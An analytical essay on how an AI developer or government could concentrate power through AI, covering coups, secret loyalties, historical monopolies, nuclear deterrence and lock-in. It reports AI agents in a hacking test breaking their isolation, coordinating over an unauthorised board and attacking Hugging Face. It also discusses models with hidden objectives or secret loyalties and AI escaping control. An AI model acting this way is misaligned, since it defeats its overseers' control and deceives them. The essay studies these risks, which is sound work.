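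Hadshar's forum post *New 80k problem profile* points out that automation both lowers the value of most people's labour and gives small groups large AI workforces.

AGI as defined here would replace only some of the people a ruler needs. It could do the work of analysts, planners and censors, but physically controlling the streets takes soldiers or robots. A developer that reached AGI before anyone had capable robots would still need many people to carry out its orders, unless it had a weapon so threatening that nobody dared to resist.

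### Three risk factors for a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could seize power, including in an established democracy, by using AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. The paper names three factors that would raise the risk.

One is an AI workforce with a *singular loyalty*, which obeys one leader and nobody else. Armies would probably be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but competition could lead them to hurry. A powerful head of state could then press for systems that put his orders above the law. Even without robots, loyal systems in the civil service would help him watch, censor and target his opponents. Strikes would have little effect if the government didn't need the strikers' labor. The new ruler could also later replace the people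 who had helped him, which would give a general who thought ahead a good reason not to help.

Another is a *secret loyalty*, in which an AI system appears to serve an organisation but secretly serves someone else. Human spies have to be recruited one by one, but an entire AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems. Davidson and colleagues think the greatest danger comes from leaders of AI projects, especially leaders who have already replaced their employees with AI that obeys only them. Those leaders would not need to tell any human employee about the plan.

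The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to dangerous capabilities. A few executives or officials might have planning, persuasion and hacking tools that nobody else could match, and could use them to gather power gradually until a coup became feasible.

These risk factors would help different people. Singular loyalty is most useful to a president or general who can already give lawful orders and wants to give unlawful ones. A company leader has no right to command an army and would need secret loyalties to do it. Exclusive access depends most on the developer's lead, because it ends when a rival releases a similar model.

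No one has attempted a coup of this kind, so the evidence can bear only on separate steps of the argument.

### How far governments depend on AI now

In December 2026 OpenAI made its tools available to state and local government employees across California. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California’s public servants*, agencies pay no monthly per-user platform fee and get a 50% discount on usage. The company suggests using the tools to review complex documents and manage budgets.

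The agreement creates little dependence so far. It has no minimum number of users and no spending commitment, so an agency unhappy with ChatGPT can stop using it. That could change if agencies stopped employing people who could do the work without it. The state would then face the same hold-up problem as a firm that has dismissed its accountants, but unlike the firm, the state can't close down or move to another line of business.

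A government may also be unable to see how a system works. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* warns that public services could become private black boxes, because it is unclear how the models store and process people's data. The paper is mainly concerned with privacy, but the same opacity would help hide a system's secret loyalty to its maker. Officials who can't find out where a benefits system sends its data are unlikely to notice if it treats its maker's critics differently.

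Luukas Ilves, Estonia's former government chief information officer, is much more hopeful. In ChinaTalk's *The Agentic State*, he argues that AI agents are good at the routine intellectual work that governments do slowly and badly. He also thinks citizens with coding agents may soon have better technology than their governments. His interviewer had made one freedom-of-information request in seven years, then made five in two weeks. If AI makes it this much easier to question officials, the public could gain some power too, though officials may need AI to handle the extra requests.

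### One author's probabilities

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post of 26 November for Forethought's newsletter, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. Routes involving only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%.

Both figures are conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on somebody solving the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there is an even chance that both happen, the 23% contributes about 12 percentage points to the overall probability. The post's estimate doesn't cover the cases where at least one of them doesn't happen.

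These are one person's judgements, which combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The ranges are wide, so the difference between 23% and, say, 15% means very little. The relative size of the routes is more informative because readers can check the reasons behind it.

Most of the 23% comes from routes in which a head of government takes part. The two largest contributors are an autocratic state pulling ahead of its democratic rivals in AI and an elected leader joining forces with a leading AI company. The figure for a company leader acting alone is low, according to nonplus, mainly because the government could notice the company's growing power and step in.

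A president and a developer could each supply what the other lacks. In Mann's terms, the president has military and political power, and the developer has a large share of economic and ideological power. Stead and Hobbs mention a government that combines its security apparatus with AI to repress its citizens. This would be much easier for a ruler than for a company, which would have to build such an apparatus from nothing. An alliance also removes an obstacle the company would face alone, because the government that ought to stop it is now its partner.

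The 8% depends heavily on the government noticing in time. Suppose a government has an 80% chance of noticing a dangerous company and an 80% chance of stopping one it has noticed. The government then fails to stop the company 36% of the time. If the company hides its best models and the chance of noticing falls to 40%, the government fails 68% of the time.

Others are more worried about company leaders. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* calls it "all-too-plausible" that a chief executive could effectively become dictator of the world. This does not quite happen in either scenario of the group's earlier *AI 2027*. In one, the AI escapes everyone's control, and in the other, the government partly nationalises AI in time, leaving the chief executive with one of several seats on an oversight committee. Much of the disagreement with nonplus seems to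 be about whether a government would intervene that early.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The clearest recent test of whether a state can impose its will on a leading AI company began as a contract dispute. Anthropic supplied Claude to the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The company's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions.

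Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. On 27 February President Trump instead told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label designed for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

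Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation, made under another law, while it considered the case. For the time being, Anthropic could not get defence contracts but could work with the rest of the government.

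The ban did less damage than it might have. In April the White House was negotiating for access to Mythos, and the NSA, part of the Department of Defense, was using it. By the end of November Anthropic had signed the White House accord and sold shares to the public at one of the highest valuations in the world.

The dispute is only limited evidence that states can stop companies. The government cut Anthropic off from military work, but it did not get the terms it wanted, and a court restrained its attempt to punish the company. The June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is better evidence, because Anthropic complied with the government's order.

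In February, the government could risk a fight with Anthropic because OpenAI sold a similar model. If Claude had been 32 times as capable as any alternative, a ban would have hurt the army more than the company. The government would then have had to seize the model or accept the company's terms. It can still seize the model as long as soldiers and police obey it and the company's data centres are within its reach.

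The case is also relevant to the route in which a president and a company act together. Anthropic refused to let the government use its model for mass surveillance, much as an official might refuse an improper order. But one supplier's refusal matters little if another agrees. OpenAI said its agreement also contained limits, which suggests that competition doesn't always remove such restrictions. However, outsiders can't easily check how the department uses either model.

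### Is a single government any safer?

Amodei doesn't want to simply hand the technology to the state. In a CBS interview that Obsolete quotes, he said he was concerned that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He would prefer oversight or joint governance by several democratically elected governments, which he said would take years.

The estimates by nonplus support the first half of this, since they place most of the risk with heads of government. The timing is harder to defend. Obsolete cites Amodei's statement that powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year, so a system of joint governance that takes years might come too late, and his company would keep deciding for itself in the meantime.

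The newsletter's more basic objection is that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build AI that replaces human labour at all, and that no company has put that question to the public. Anthropic and a non-profit did ask around 1,000 Americans to help revise the written principles that guide Claude, but Anthropic decided what to do with the answers. The newsletter compares Amodei to an entrepreneur who is the first to develop nuclear weapons and is merely open to governments having a say in their use.

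The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Claude is mostly a commercial product that millions of people use for ordinary work, and few people would want a government to own every such product. The comparison fits an unreleased system that could overwhelm a state's defences better.

On 30 November Amodei published a second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with five principles for legislation. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a government could block the training, internal use and release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, provided it followed a defined administrative process. Developers would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model. This partly answers Obsolete's charge, because it would give a government a veto over the most important work.

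Hot Air gives a different reason for suspicion, arguing that the outside auditors would come from a safety movement with close financial and personal ties to Anthropic, so the company's friends would supervise its competitors. The article is openly hostile and assumes the worst about people's motives, but the conflict of interest would be real if the same donors funded both a developer and its auditors. A law could exclude anyone with recent ties to a developer, but that would rule out many of the people who know the most about the subject.

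### Losing power without a coup

The argument so far assumes that somebody tries to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how most people could lose power even if nobody tries to seize it.

They start from the premise that governments, markets and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because these institutions needed people. An economy needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers and soldiers. As AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in each role, the institutions have less reason to look after the people it replaces. Managers and officials who resist the change lose out to those who go along with it.

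Taxation is an example of how this would work. In the earlier example where machines substitute easily for people, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 13%. If the state taxes all income at the same rate, workers' share of tax revenue falls by the same amount. The government would then get 87% of its revenue from the owners of machines, so it would have a much stronger reason to keep them happy than to listen to everyone else.

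People could still vote to tax the owners, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that pressure in one area weakens resistance in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which leads to rules that let them replace more workers. People might see what was happening and still be unable to coordinate against it.

The weakest step in this argument is from losing bargaining power to losing all influence. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments work hard to please them because they vote. Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil, although some other countries that live on oil income are dictatorships. A population that secured its rights before it lost its economic importance might therefore keep them, but both examples involve states that still need human soldiers and officials.

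Gradual disempowerment doesn't need a leading developer. Competition between equal companies might even speed it up, because none could afford to keep expensive human workers. The process might also leave nobody in charge, not even the owners. It is therefore a reason to fear that ordinary people will lose power, but little reason to think that the first developer will gain it.

Hadshar expects something between this and a coup. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she said she was very concerned about military power grabs but also expected messier changes that look more like present-day politics. AI will make some people extremely rich, perhaps a whole sector rather than one person or company, and that wealth will affect who has power. A developer could then gain a lot of influence over a state without planning to rule it.

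### Does the developer control its own system?

Anyone who wants to rule through AI needs the AI to obey. Events in July 2026 gave strong reason to doubt that it would.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. The agents had been taking part in a test of their hacking abilities.

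METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its investigation in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main purpose was to understand how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers.

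In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year. Görgen (2026) reports in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the company had not noticed.

These agents broke OpenAI's rules in pursuit of a test score, not as part of a plan by its leaders to gain power, and the company was slow to find out. If a developer can't keep its agents apart in a test, it can't be confident that they would follow its orders in a coup. It also couldn't rehearse the coup safely, because a rehearsal that went wrong could expose the plan.

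This makes a careful person less likely to attempt a power grab while AI remains unreliable, but it does less to deter someone who is reckless or who wrongly believes that his systems are under control. The incident also shows that large numbers of AI agents can coordinate an attack without human organisers, an ability a plotter would want. Better alignment would reduce the danger of AI escaping control, but would also make it a more dependable tool for whoever commanded it.

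Unreliable AI systems wouldn't leave power with the public either. Cotra warns that if the systems running the American and Chinese armies both had aims their makers never intended, they might cooperate against both governments, even if the two systems' aims differed. The rulers of both countries could lose control of their armies without warning.

### The argument over handing decisions to AI

Late in November, Axios reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and that executives at other companies were pushing back. Critics call the idea "handoverism". Obsolete adds that a slide from several years ago, made public in a lawsuit, described the company's vision of a better world as "utopia ruled by god in a box".

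Amodei rejected the charge. In a reply that thezvi reproduces, he called turning government over to AI a terrible idea and compared it to autocracy. He said people have defended autocracy for thousands of years by claiming that autocrats decide faster or better, and he thinks societies should not give up self-determination for efficiency, even if the claim is true. He distinguished this from letting AI do whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, on which he has mixed views. He also said Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build one frontier model after another without meaningful human supervision.

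The distinction between delegating tasks to AI and letting it govern is sound but hard to maintain. A minister who has AI draft a budget and approves it after reading a summary has delegated a task. But if she has approved 200 budgets in a row without changing anything, and could not say what was wrong with a bad one, the AI is governing in practice, even if nobody decided to hand over power.

thezvi doubts that the companies have an alternative. As he describes it, most of them know that a handover is unpopular and a bad solution, speak vaguely about democracy and hope that wiser AI will help them to think of something. He considers not building superintelligence the only other plan that isn't at least as bad. Boaz Barak of OpenAI thinks people can stay in control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping well-behaved systems ahead of badly behaved ones, but he accepts that the current path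 won't achieve this. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, wants companies to tell governments how much of their work on AI they have automated.

Developers would keep more power after a handover than it seems. Someone has to choose the values and rules that the governing AI follows, and whoever trains it is in the best position to do that. A company that handed decisions to an AI it had designed would still shape those decisions through values and rules that nobody could later change.

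### AI that refuses illegal orders

One way to replace the check that reluctant soldiers provide is to build AI that refuses orders in the same circumstances. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, especially when the agents do government work. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever the person in charge wanted them to.

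A law-following AI system would have had a fairly clear case in Seoul. Yoon's martial law decree banned the National Assembly's activities, although the constitution gives the Assembly the power to end martial law. A system that recognised this would have refused to block the Assembly's doors, and so would every copy of it, whereas human soldiers are less predictable.

Many seizures of power are not obviously illegal. A leader may first persuade parliament to pass emergency laws, or fill the courts with supporters who then approve what he does. An AI that obeyed the letter of the law would help him at each step. If it instead refused because it detected a threat to democracy, it would be making a political judgement, and its developer would have influenced how it made such judgements. In a disputed election, two people might each claim to be the lawful president, and the AI's choice between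 them could decide who takes office.

Davidson and colleagues propose clear rules for the legitimate use of AI and technical measures to enforce them. Governments could decide in advance which orders need approval from more than one person, and whose ruling the system should follow if officials disagree. This would leave less to the AI's judgement. Such rules would not help against a developer who used an internal version without the restrictions, or who gave the system a secret loyalty that overrode them.

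### Can an audit find a secret loyalty?

The best-known experiment on hidden aims is fairly encouraging. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that had scored its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the aim. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not see its parameters or training data, did not.

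An outside auditor with only an ordinary customer's access is in the same position as the fourth team. One experiment with four teams can't establish how much each kind of access helps, but the result is a good argument for giving auditors the parameters and the training data.

Even so, a real secret loyalty would be harder to find. The teams in the experiment knew something was wrong with the model, and its odd behaviour appeared in ordinary conversations. A loyalty to one executive might not affect the model's behaviour until a rare political crisis, and its designers could use a much more capable model. An audit that finds nothing is therefore some evidence that a system is safe, but not proof.

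Auditors would also have to examine the earlier AI systems that helped build the one under review. A compromised system could pass its loyalty on to the next generation, so auditing only the finished product might miss where the problem began. Companies could keep records of who ordered each training run and what data went into it, in a form that no single executive can alter. If auditors checked these records, a plotter would have to deceive the people who keep them as well as the people who test the model.

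### Giving every branch the same AI

Davidson and colleagues also recommend sharing the most advanced AI with several parts of society and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A parliament with its own AI could check the economic model behind a minister's tax plan, and a court with its own AI could examine evidence that only AI can interpret.

Giving every branch of government the same AI software would preserve the executive's advantage over the legislature, while giving each branch the same amount of computing power would remove most of it. Suppose the executive has 2 million staff and the legislature has 30,000, a ratio of about 67 to 1. If the software makes every employee ten times as productive, the ratio stays the same. If equal computing power instead gives each branch AI that does the work of a million people, the ratio falls to about 3 to 1. More computing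 power for the legislature wouldn't change the executive's control of the police, the army and the secret files.

If all the systems came from one developer, sharing them could even increase that developer's influence. The president, the parliament and the judges would all depend on the same company, and any secret loyalty in its systems would be present in every institution meant to detect it. Buying from two or three suppliers reduces this danger as long as their systems are similarly capable. If one supplier were far ahead, an institution would have to choose between the best system and an independent one.

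The majority party in a legislature would also control the legislature's system. If the president belongs to the same party, that party would have access through both branches. Separate allocations for the opposition, courts and state governments would spread access more widely, but someone would have to decide how much each received, and the groups would have reason to fight over that decision.

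All these measures would share power within one country. Görgen complains that governments in the Global South take no part while the companies and the US president agree on terms for AI that the whole world uses. If control moved from an American company to the American government, or to all three of its branches, Brazilians and Kenyans still couldn't vote out the foreigners who held it.

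## Whether such power would be unprecedented

Britain governed Kenya until 1963 and Portugal governed Brazil until 1822, and neither gave most of the inhabitants a say. Power over people who cannot vote it out is very old, so anyone who calls a developer's power unprecedented must mean something more specific. Five questions help to pin this down:

- What share of the world's or a country's resources did one actor hold?
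- How many areas of life did it control?
- How many people did it need to cooperate?
- How long did its power last?
- What ended it?

No organisation has ever controlled information, research, production and security standards worldwide. But one country was once the only one with nuclear weapons, one company governed millions of people, and a few firms have dominated industries that everyone relied on.

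### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For just over four years, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, it also produced over a quarter of world output in 1950. Yet these advantages did not let it rule the world, or even deter the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

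The main reason is that the United States had very few atomic bombs. The historian David Alan Rosenberg, in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), puts the stockpile at two at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. The military kept the bombs in pieces, and 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. Only about 30 aircraft could carry them.

In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. They did not expect the Soviet Union, which had just won a war in which it lost about 27 million people, to surrender.

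American leaders also overestimated how long their lead would last. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, almost four years too late. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) suggests that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

Politics at home also held the government back. American voters wanted their soldiers home, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to 1.6 million in 1947. President Truman kept the bombs under a civilian commission and refused in July 1948 to hand them over to the military. A few public figures, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control, but Truman never adopted the idea.

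The United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly on certain conditions. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that a United Nations authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country. No state would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would destroy its bombs only once the system was working, whereas the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none at the end of the year, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet agreement.

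A lead in AI might be easier to exploit than the American lead in nuclear weapons was. The United States needed years to turn one working bomb into a large arsenal, and by then it had a nuclear-armed rival. An AGI developer can copy a trained model onto every suitable chip it owns almost at once, so it would have a large AI workforce from the start. But it would still have to build any drones or factories that the workforce designed, and the leading developer now seems to be about three months ahead of its closest competitor, while the United States had a four-year lead.

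### A company with an army

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company as a trading firm in 1600. In 1765, after the company had defeated his army, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. It went on to run courts, make war and govern most of the Indian subcontinent, directly or through allied princes.

A private company has held military and political power before. William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019) reports that the East India Company had only 35 permanent employees at its head office a century after its founding, and that by 1803 it had an army of about 200,000 men, twice the size of Britain's.

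The British state took 85 years to replace the East India Company. The company nearly went bankrupt in 1772, partly because of a famine in Bengal and its expensive wars, and asked the government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million in 1773 and began to regulate it. Later laws put its political decisions under a government board and took away its trading monopolies. The state had a reason to go slowly, because taxes on the company's tea provided roughly a tenth of British government revenue in the early nineteenth century.

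The East India Company depended on a huge number of people who could turn against it. Most of its soldiers were Indian, and Indian bankers financed many of its wars. In 1857 much of its army rebelled. Dalrymple's *The Last Mughal* (2006) says that all but 7,796 of the Bengal army's 139,000 Indian soldiers turned against the British. Britain suppressed the rebellion with great brutality, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the company's territories and army to the Crown.

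The East India Company is the closest precedent for an AI developer that rules, and it supports both sides of the argument. It shows that a company can get an army and a tax base by making itself useful to a weak government, as the Mughal emperor's had become. But Parliament could always change the company's charter, its directors lived in London under British law, and it needed British troops to survive the rebellion that began when its Indian soldiers mutinied in 1857. An AI developer whose machines did the work of soldiers would not face the same kind of mutiny, though its machines might disobey for other reasons.

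### Monopolies that American courts ended

Standard Oil controlled about 90% of American oil refining by around 1880. The federal government sued it in November 1906, and in May 1911 the Supreme Court ordered it to split into 34 companies. By then the company's share of refining had fallen to about 64%, because new oil fields in Texas and elsewhere had given rise to competitors. John D. Rockefeller, its founder, kept his shares in the successor companies and became much richer as their prices rose.

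AT&T ran about 80% of American telephones and employed around a million people. A 1956 settlement with the government required it to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, mostly without charge. The government sued again in 1974. In 1982 the company agreed to be broken up, and it gave up its local telephone businesses on 1 January 1984.

These cases show that courts can break up a very large company, but that doing so takes a long time. If AI software efficiency kept growing at its recent rate, it would rise roughly a hundredfold during a case as long as Standard Oil's and more than ten-thousandfold during one as long as AT&T's. By the time a judge chose a remedy, the company would no longer resemble the one described in the evidence. The 1956 settlement may be the more useful model, because compulsory licensing can help rivals without breaking up the company.

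| Case | What it held | Areas it controlled | Whose cooperation it needed | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Every atomic bomb | Nuclear warfare | Scientists, aircrews, Congress, voters | 4 years | A rival's bomb |
| East India Company | Most of the Indian subcontinent by the end | Trade, taxes, courts, war | Indian soldiers and bankers, Parliament | 93 years of rule | A rebellion, then the state |
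| Standard Oil | About 90% of American refining at its peak | One industry | Workers, railways | About 30 years | New competitors, then the Supreme Court |
| AT&T | About 80% of American telephones | One industry | A million employees, regulators | About 70 years | A settlement with the government |

There are precedents for a developer with a national monopoly, or even with its own territory and troops. If it controlled most of the world's production, its share of resources would exceed that of any organisation in the table. AI would make the biggest difference to the developer's need for cooperation. Every organisation listed needed large numbers of people, and several lost power when those people, or the government above them, stopped cooperating.

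### Do inventors win?

The claim that the first developer of AGI would dominate assumes that being first matters. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes this for earlier technologies, arguing that countries rose by spreading *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity, throughout their economies. These technologies keep improving, have uses in many industries and work well alongside other inventions.

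Ding disputes the theory that a country gets ahead by dominating a few fast-growing industries. Britain's cotton mills are the usual example from the first industrial revolution, but in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding says the slower spread of iron machine-making through the rest of the British economy mattered more. Germany later led the world in chemistry, but the United States overtook Britain with the help of machine tools and standardised manufacturing. American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the important innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, according to the *New Yorker*'s account of Ding's book.

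Ding uses Japan as a counterexample to the older theory, under which Japan should have taken the lead. It dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but its income per person peaked at about 85% of the American level in the early 1990s. Ding argues that Japan did not take the lead because computers spread faster and more widely through American industry. He attributes this difference to training, because a country needs many ordinary engineers who can apply a technology, and it gets them from institutions such as the evening lectures of the first industrial revolution or modern computer science degrees.

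A follower with weaker AI could gain more productivity than the leader by using AI more widely. Suppose the leader's AI triples the productivity of firms that use it, but only 10% of its economy uses it. Its average productivity rises to 1.2 times its old level. If the follower's AI only doubles productivity but half of its economy uses it, its average rises to 1.5 times. If use reached 90% in both countries, the leader would be far ahead, at 2.8 times against 1.9. Ding's argument therefore depends on technology spreading slowly and at different speeds.

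Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, question whether Ding's theory can guide anyone now. Daniel Drezner objects that people can identify a general-purpose technology only after the fact, and that its effects take so long to appear that politicians have little reason to plan for them. Ding answers that researchers can look for such technologies early, for example by counting how many kinds of patent mention them. He also thinks governments can at least use the theory to avoid harmful policies, such as turning away Chinese students who would become AI engineers in America.

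Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask the most important question here, which is whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers quickly and could spread by replicating itself. Ding's reply to his reviewers does not address this. The slow step in his history is training people to use the technology, but an AI that could do engineering would already have the necessary skill. A firm that wanted to reorganise around AI could have the AI plan the reorganisation. Buildings, machines and permits would still take time, but the shortage of engineers at the centre of his theory would largely disappear.

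Self-spreading AI would not necessarily favour its inventor. If the developer sells it everywhere, other countries may benefit almost as quickly as the developer's own, but if the developer keeps it, the AI can spread only through businesses the developer controls. A developer that rents out its model over the internet can also cut off a customer, whereas a French factory that bought a British steam engine could go on using it even if Britain later banned exports. Open-weight models are more like the steam engine in this respect.

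Ding's evidence fits AI best while people still have to learn how to use it, as they do at most firms today. It also concerns which country becomes the most productive. America's rise didn't take away British citizens' votes, and the theory explains little about how power is shared within the winning country. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) proposes a framework for when an early lead in AGI fades as rivals invest and imitate, and when it reinforces itself.

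### Can AGI beat nuclear deterrence?

Military leads may work differently from economic ones, because a rival that has lost a war has no time to catch up. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might produce a sudden "wonder weapon". He also asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers.

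James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that such a weapon would let anyone conquer a nuclear-armed state. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a joint volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, begins with North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy but is very dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons broke the link between the size of a country's economy and its ability to defend itself, and that even enormous growth from AGI would not restore it.

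Fearon argues that the leader could escape this only with a first strike that destroyed all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores, and hit them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its tactics by tossing a coin, which no AI could predict from the information it would have. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb that arrived by boat.

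Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if its army is weaker. New weapons also take time to build and armies take time to learn to use them, so rivals would have a chance to respond.

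He allows that one side's conventional forces might gain a large advantage for a while if only that side could remove every intruder from its own computer networks while disabling the enemy's communications, but he does not know whether this is realistic. He also concedes that his argument would fail if AGI could control the minds of leaders or generals. An AI adviser with a secret loyalty would be a much less exotic way to influence them.

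Fearon's case against conquest is strong, but it counts mainly against a decisive strategic advantage and leaves several routes to concentrated power open. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and many of the others have no nuclear-armed ally. A state can also be safe from invasion and still lose economically. If other countries became as poor relative to the leader as North Korea is relative to the United States, the leader would control most of the world's resources without invading anyone. A nuclear arsenal also does not protect citizens from their own government, or a government from a domestic company that runs its ministries.

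The belief that being first is decisive could concentrate power even if it is false. In the same volume, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they think AGI can do, so a state that fears a disarming strike might attack first. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants played out the US government's response to AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. That would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures, which are among the checks a would-be ruler would want to remove.

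*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand whatever AGI brings instead of relying on winning the race for its security. Under this strategy, the country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against AI-enabled attacks. If these measures made a rival's lead less frightening, they would also weaken the case for giving one company or a few officials emergency powers.

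### Could AI make power permanent?

Every regime in history has either ended or not lasted very long yet. In *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought dates to October 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could change this, because an institution based on AGI could pursue almost any fixed set of goals for millions of years, and possibly trillions.

They argue that the institution could remove the usual causes of change. Digital information can outlast any ruler, so the institution could store its goals as a detailed AI mind, or as a digital copy of a human brain, and consult it whenever a new question came up. It could also check the AI systems that had replaced its officials and soldiers against the stored original, and reset any that had drifted. With enough AI workers, it could watch for internal plots and prepare for natural disasters.

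The conclusion depends on demanding conditions. Someone must have solved the alignment problem, and the paper also supposes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. It argues that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. Even people who take the idea seriously differ in how confident they are. Before the paper came out, Holden Karnofsky wrote in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* that lock-in was one of the weakest points in his own case for the importance of this century, and called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

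Storing information reliably is the easiest part. If a single stored bit has a 1% chance of flipping each year, keeping three independent copies and correcting them every year by majority vote reduces the yearly chance of a wrong result to about 0.03%. With five copies it falls to about 0.001%, and adding more can make it as small as needed.

Copies don't help against a failure that affects them all, such as a flaw in how every system interprets its goals. A rule to "protect the nation" could survive perfectly while its meaning became useless, because the country it named had changed beyond recognition. Consulting the original mind would help, but that mind might never have thought about the question and could answer it badly. What matters is the yearly risk that something brings down the whole system:

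| Yearly risk of collapse | Chance of lasting 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

With a 1% risk of falling each year, a regime lasts a century on average, close to the East India Company's 93 years of rule. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, the annual risk would have to be about one in ten million. Nobody has experience with a system that complex and that reliable, and nobody could test one for long enough to be sure of its reliability. But AI would only have to cut the annual risk from 1% to 0.1% for a regime to have a 90% chance of outlasting nearly everyone alive when it began, even though it would probably fall within a few thousand years.

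Foreign powers have ended many regimes, and Fearon's argument suggests that AGI would not easily remove nuclear-armed rivals. If so, a single country could lock in its own government but not the world's. Rivals could also agree to divide the world and leave one another alone. Each would have to trust the agreement for as long as it lasted, while trying to stop the other from inventing something that would upset it. The failure of the Baruch Plan shows how hard such an agreement is to set up, since each side fears being exposed while the other still has its weapons.

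A small ruling group is probably most vulnerable to quarrels while it is deciding whose goals the AI will preserve. Each member knows that defeat could be permanent, so each has a reason to fight now rather than wait. The members could agree on a compromise, including rules for settling later disputes, and have AI enforce it. Once that system was running, quarrels would be much less dangerous to it, because no member could recruit dissatisfied officials.

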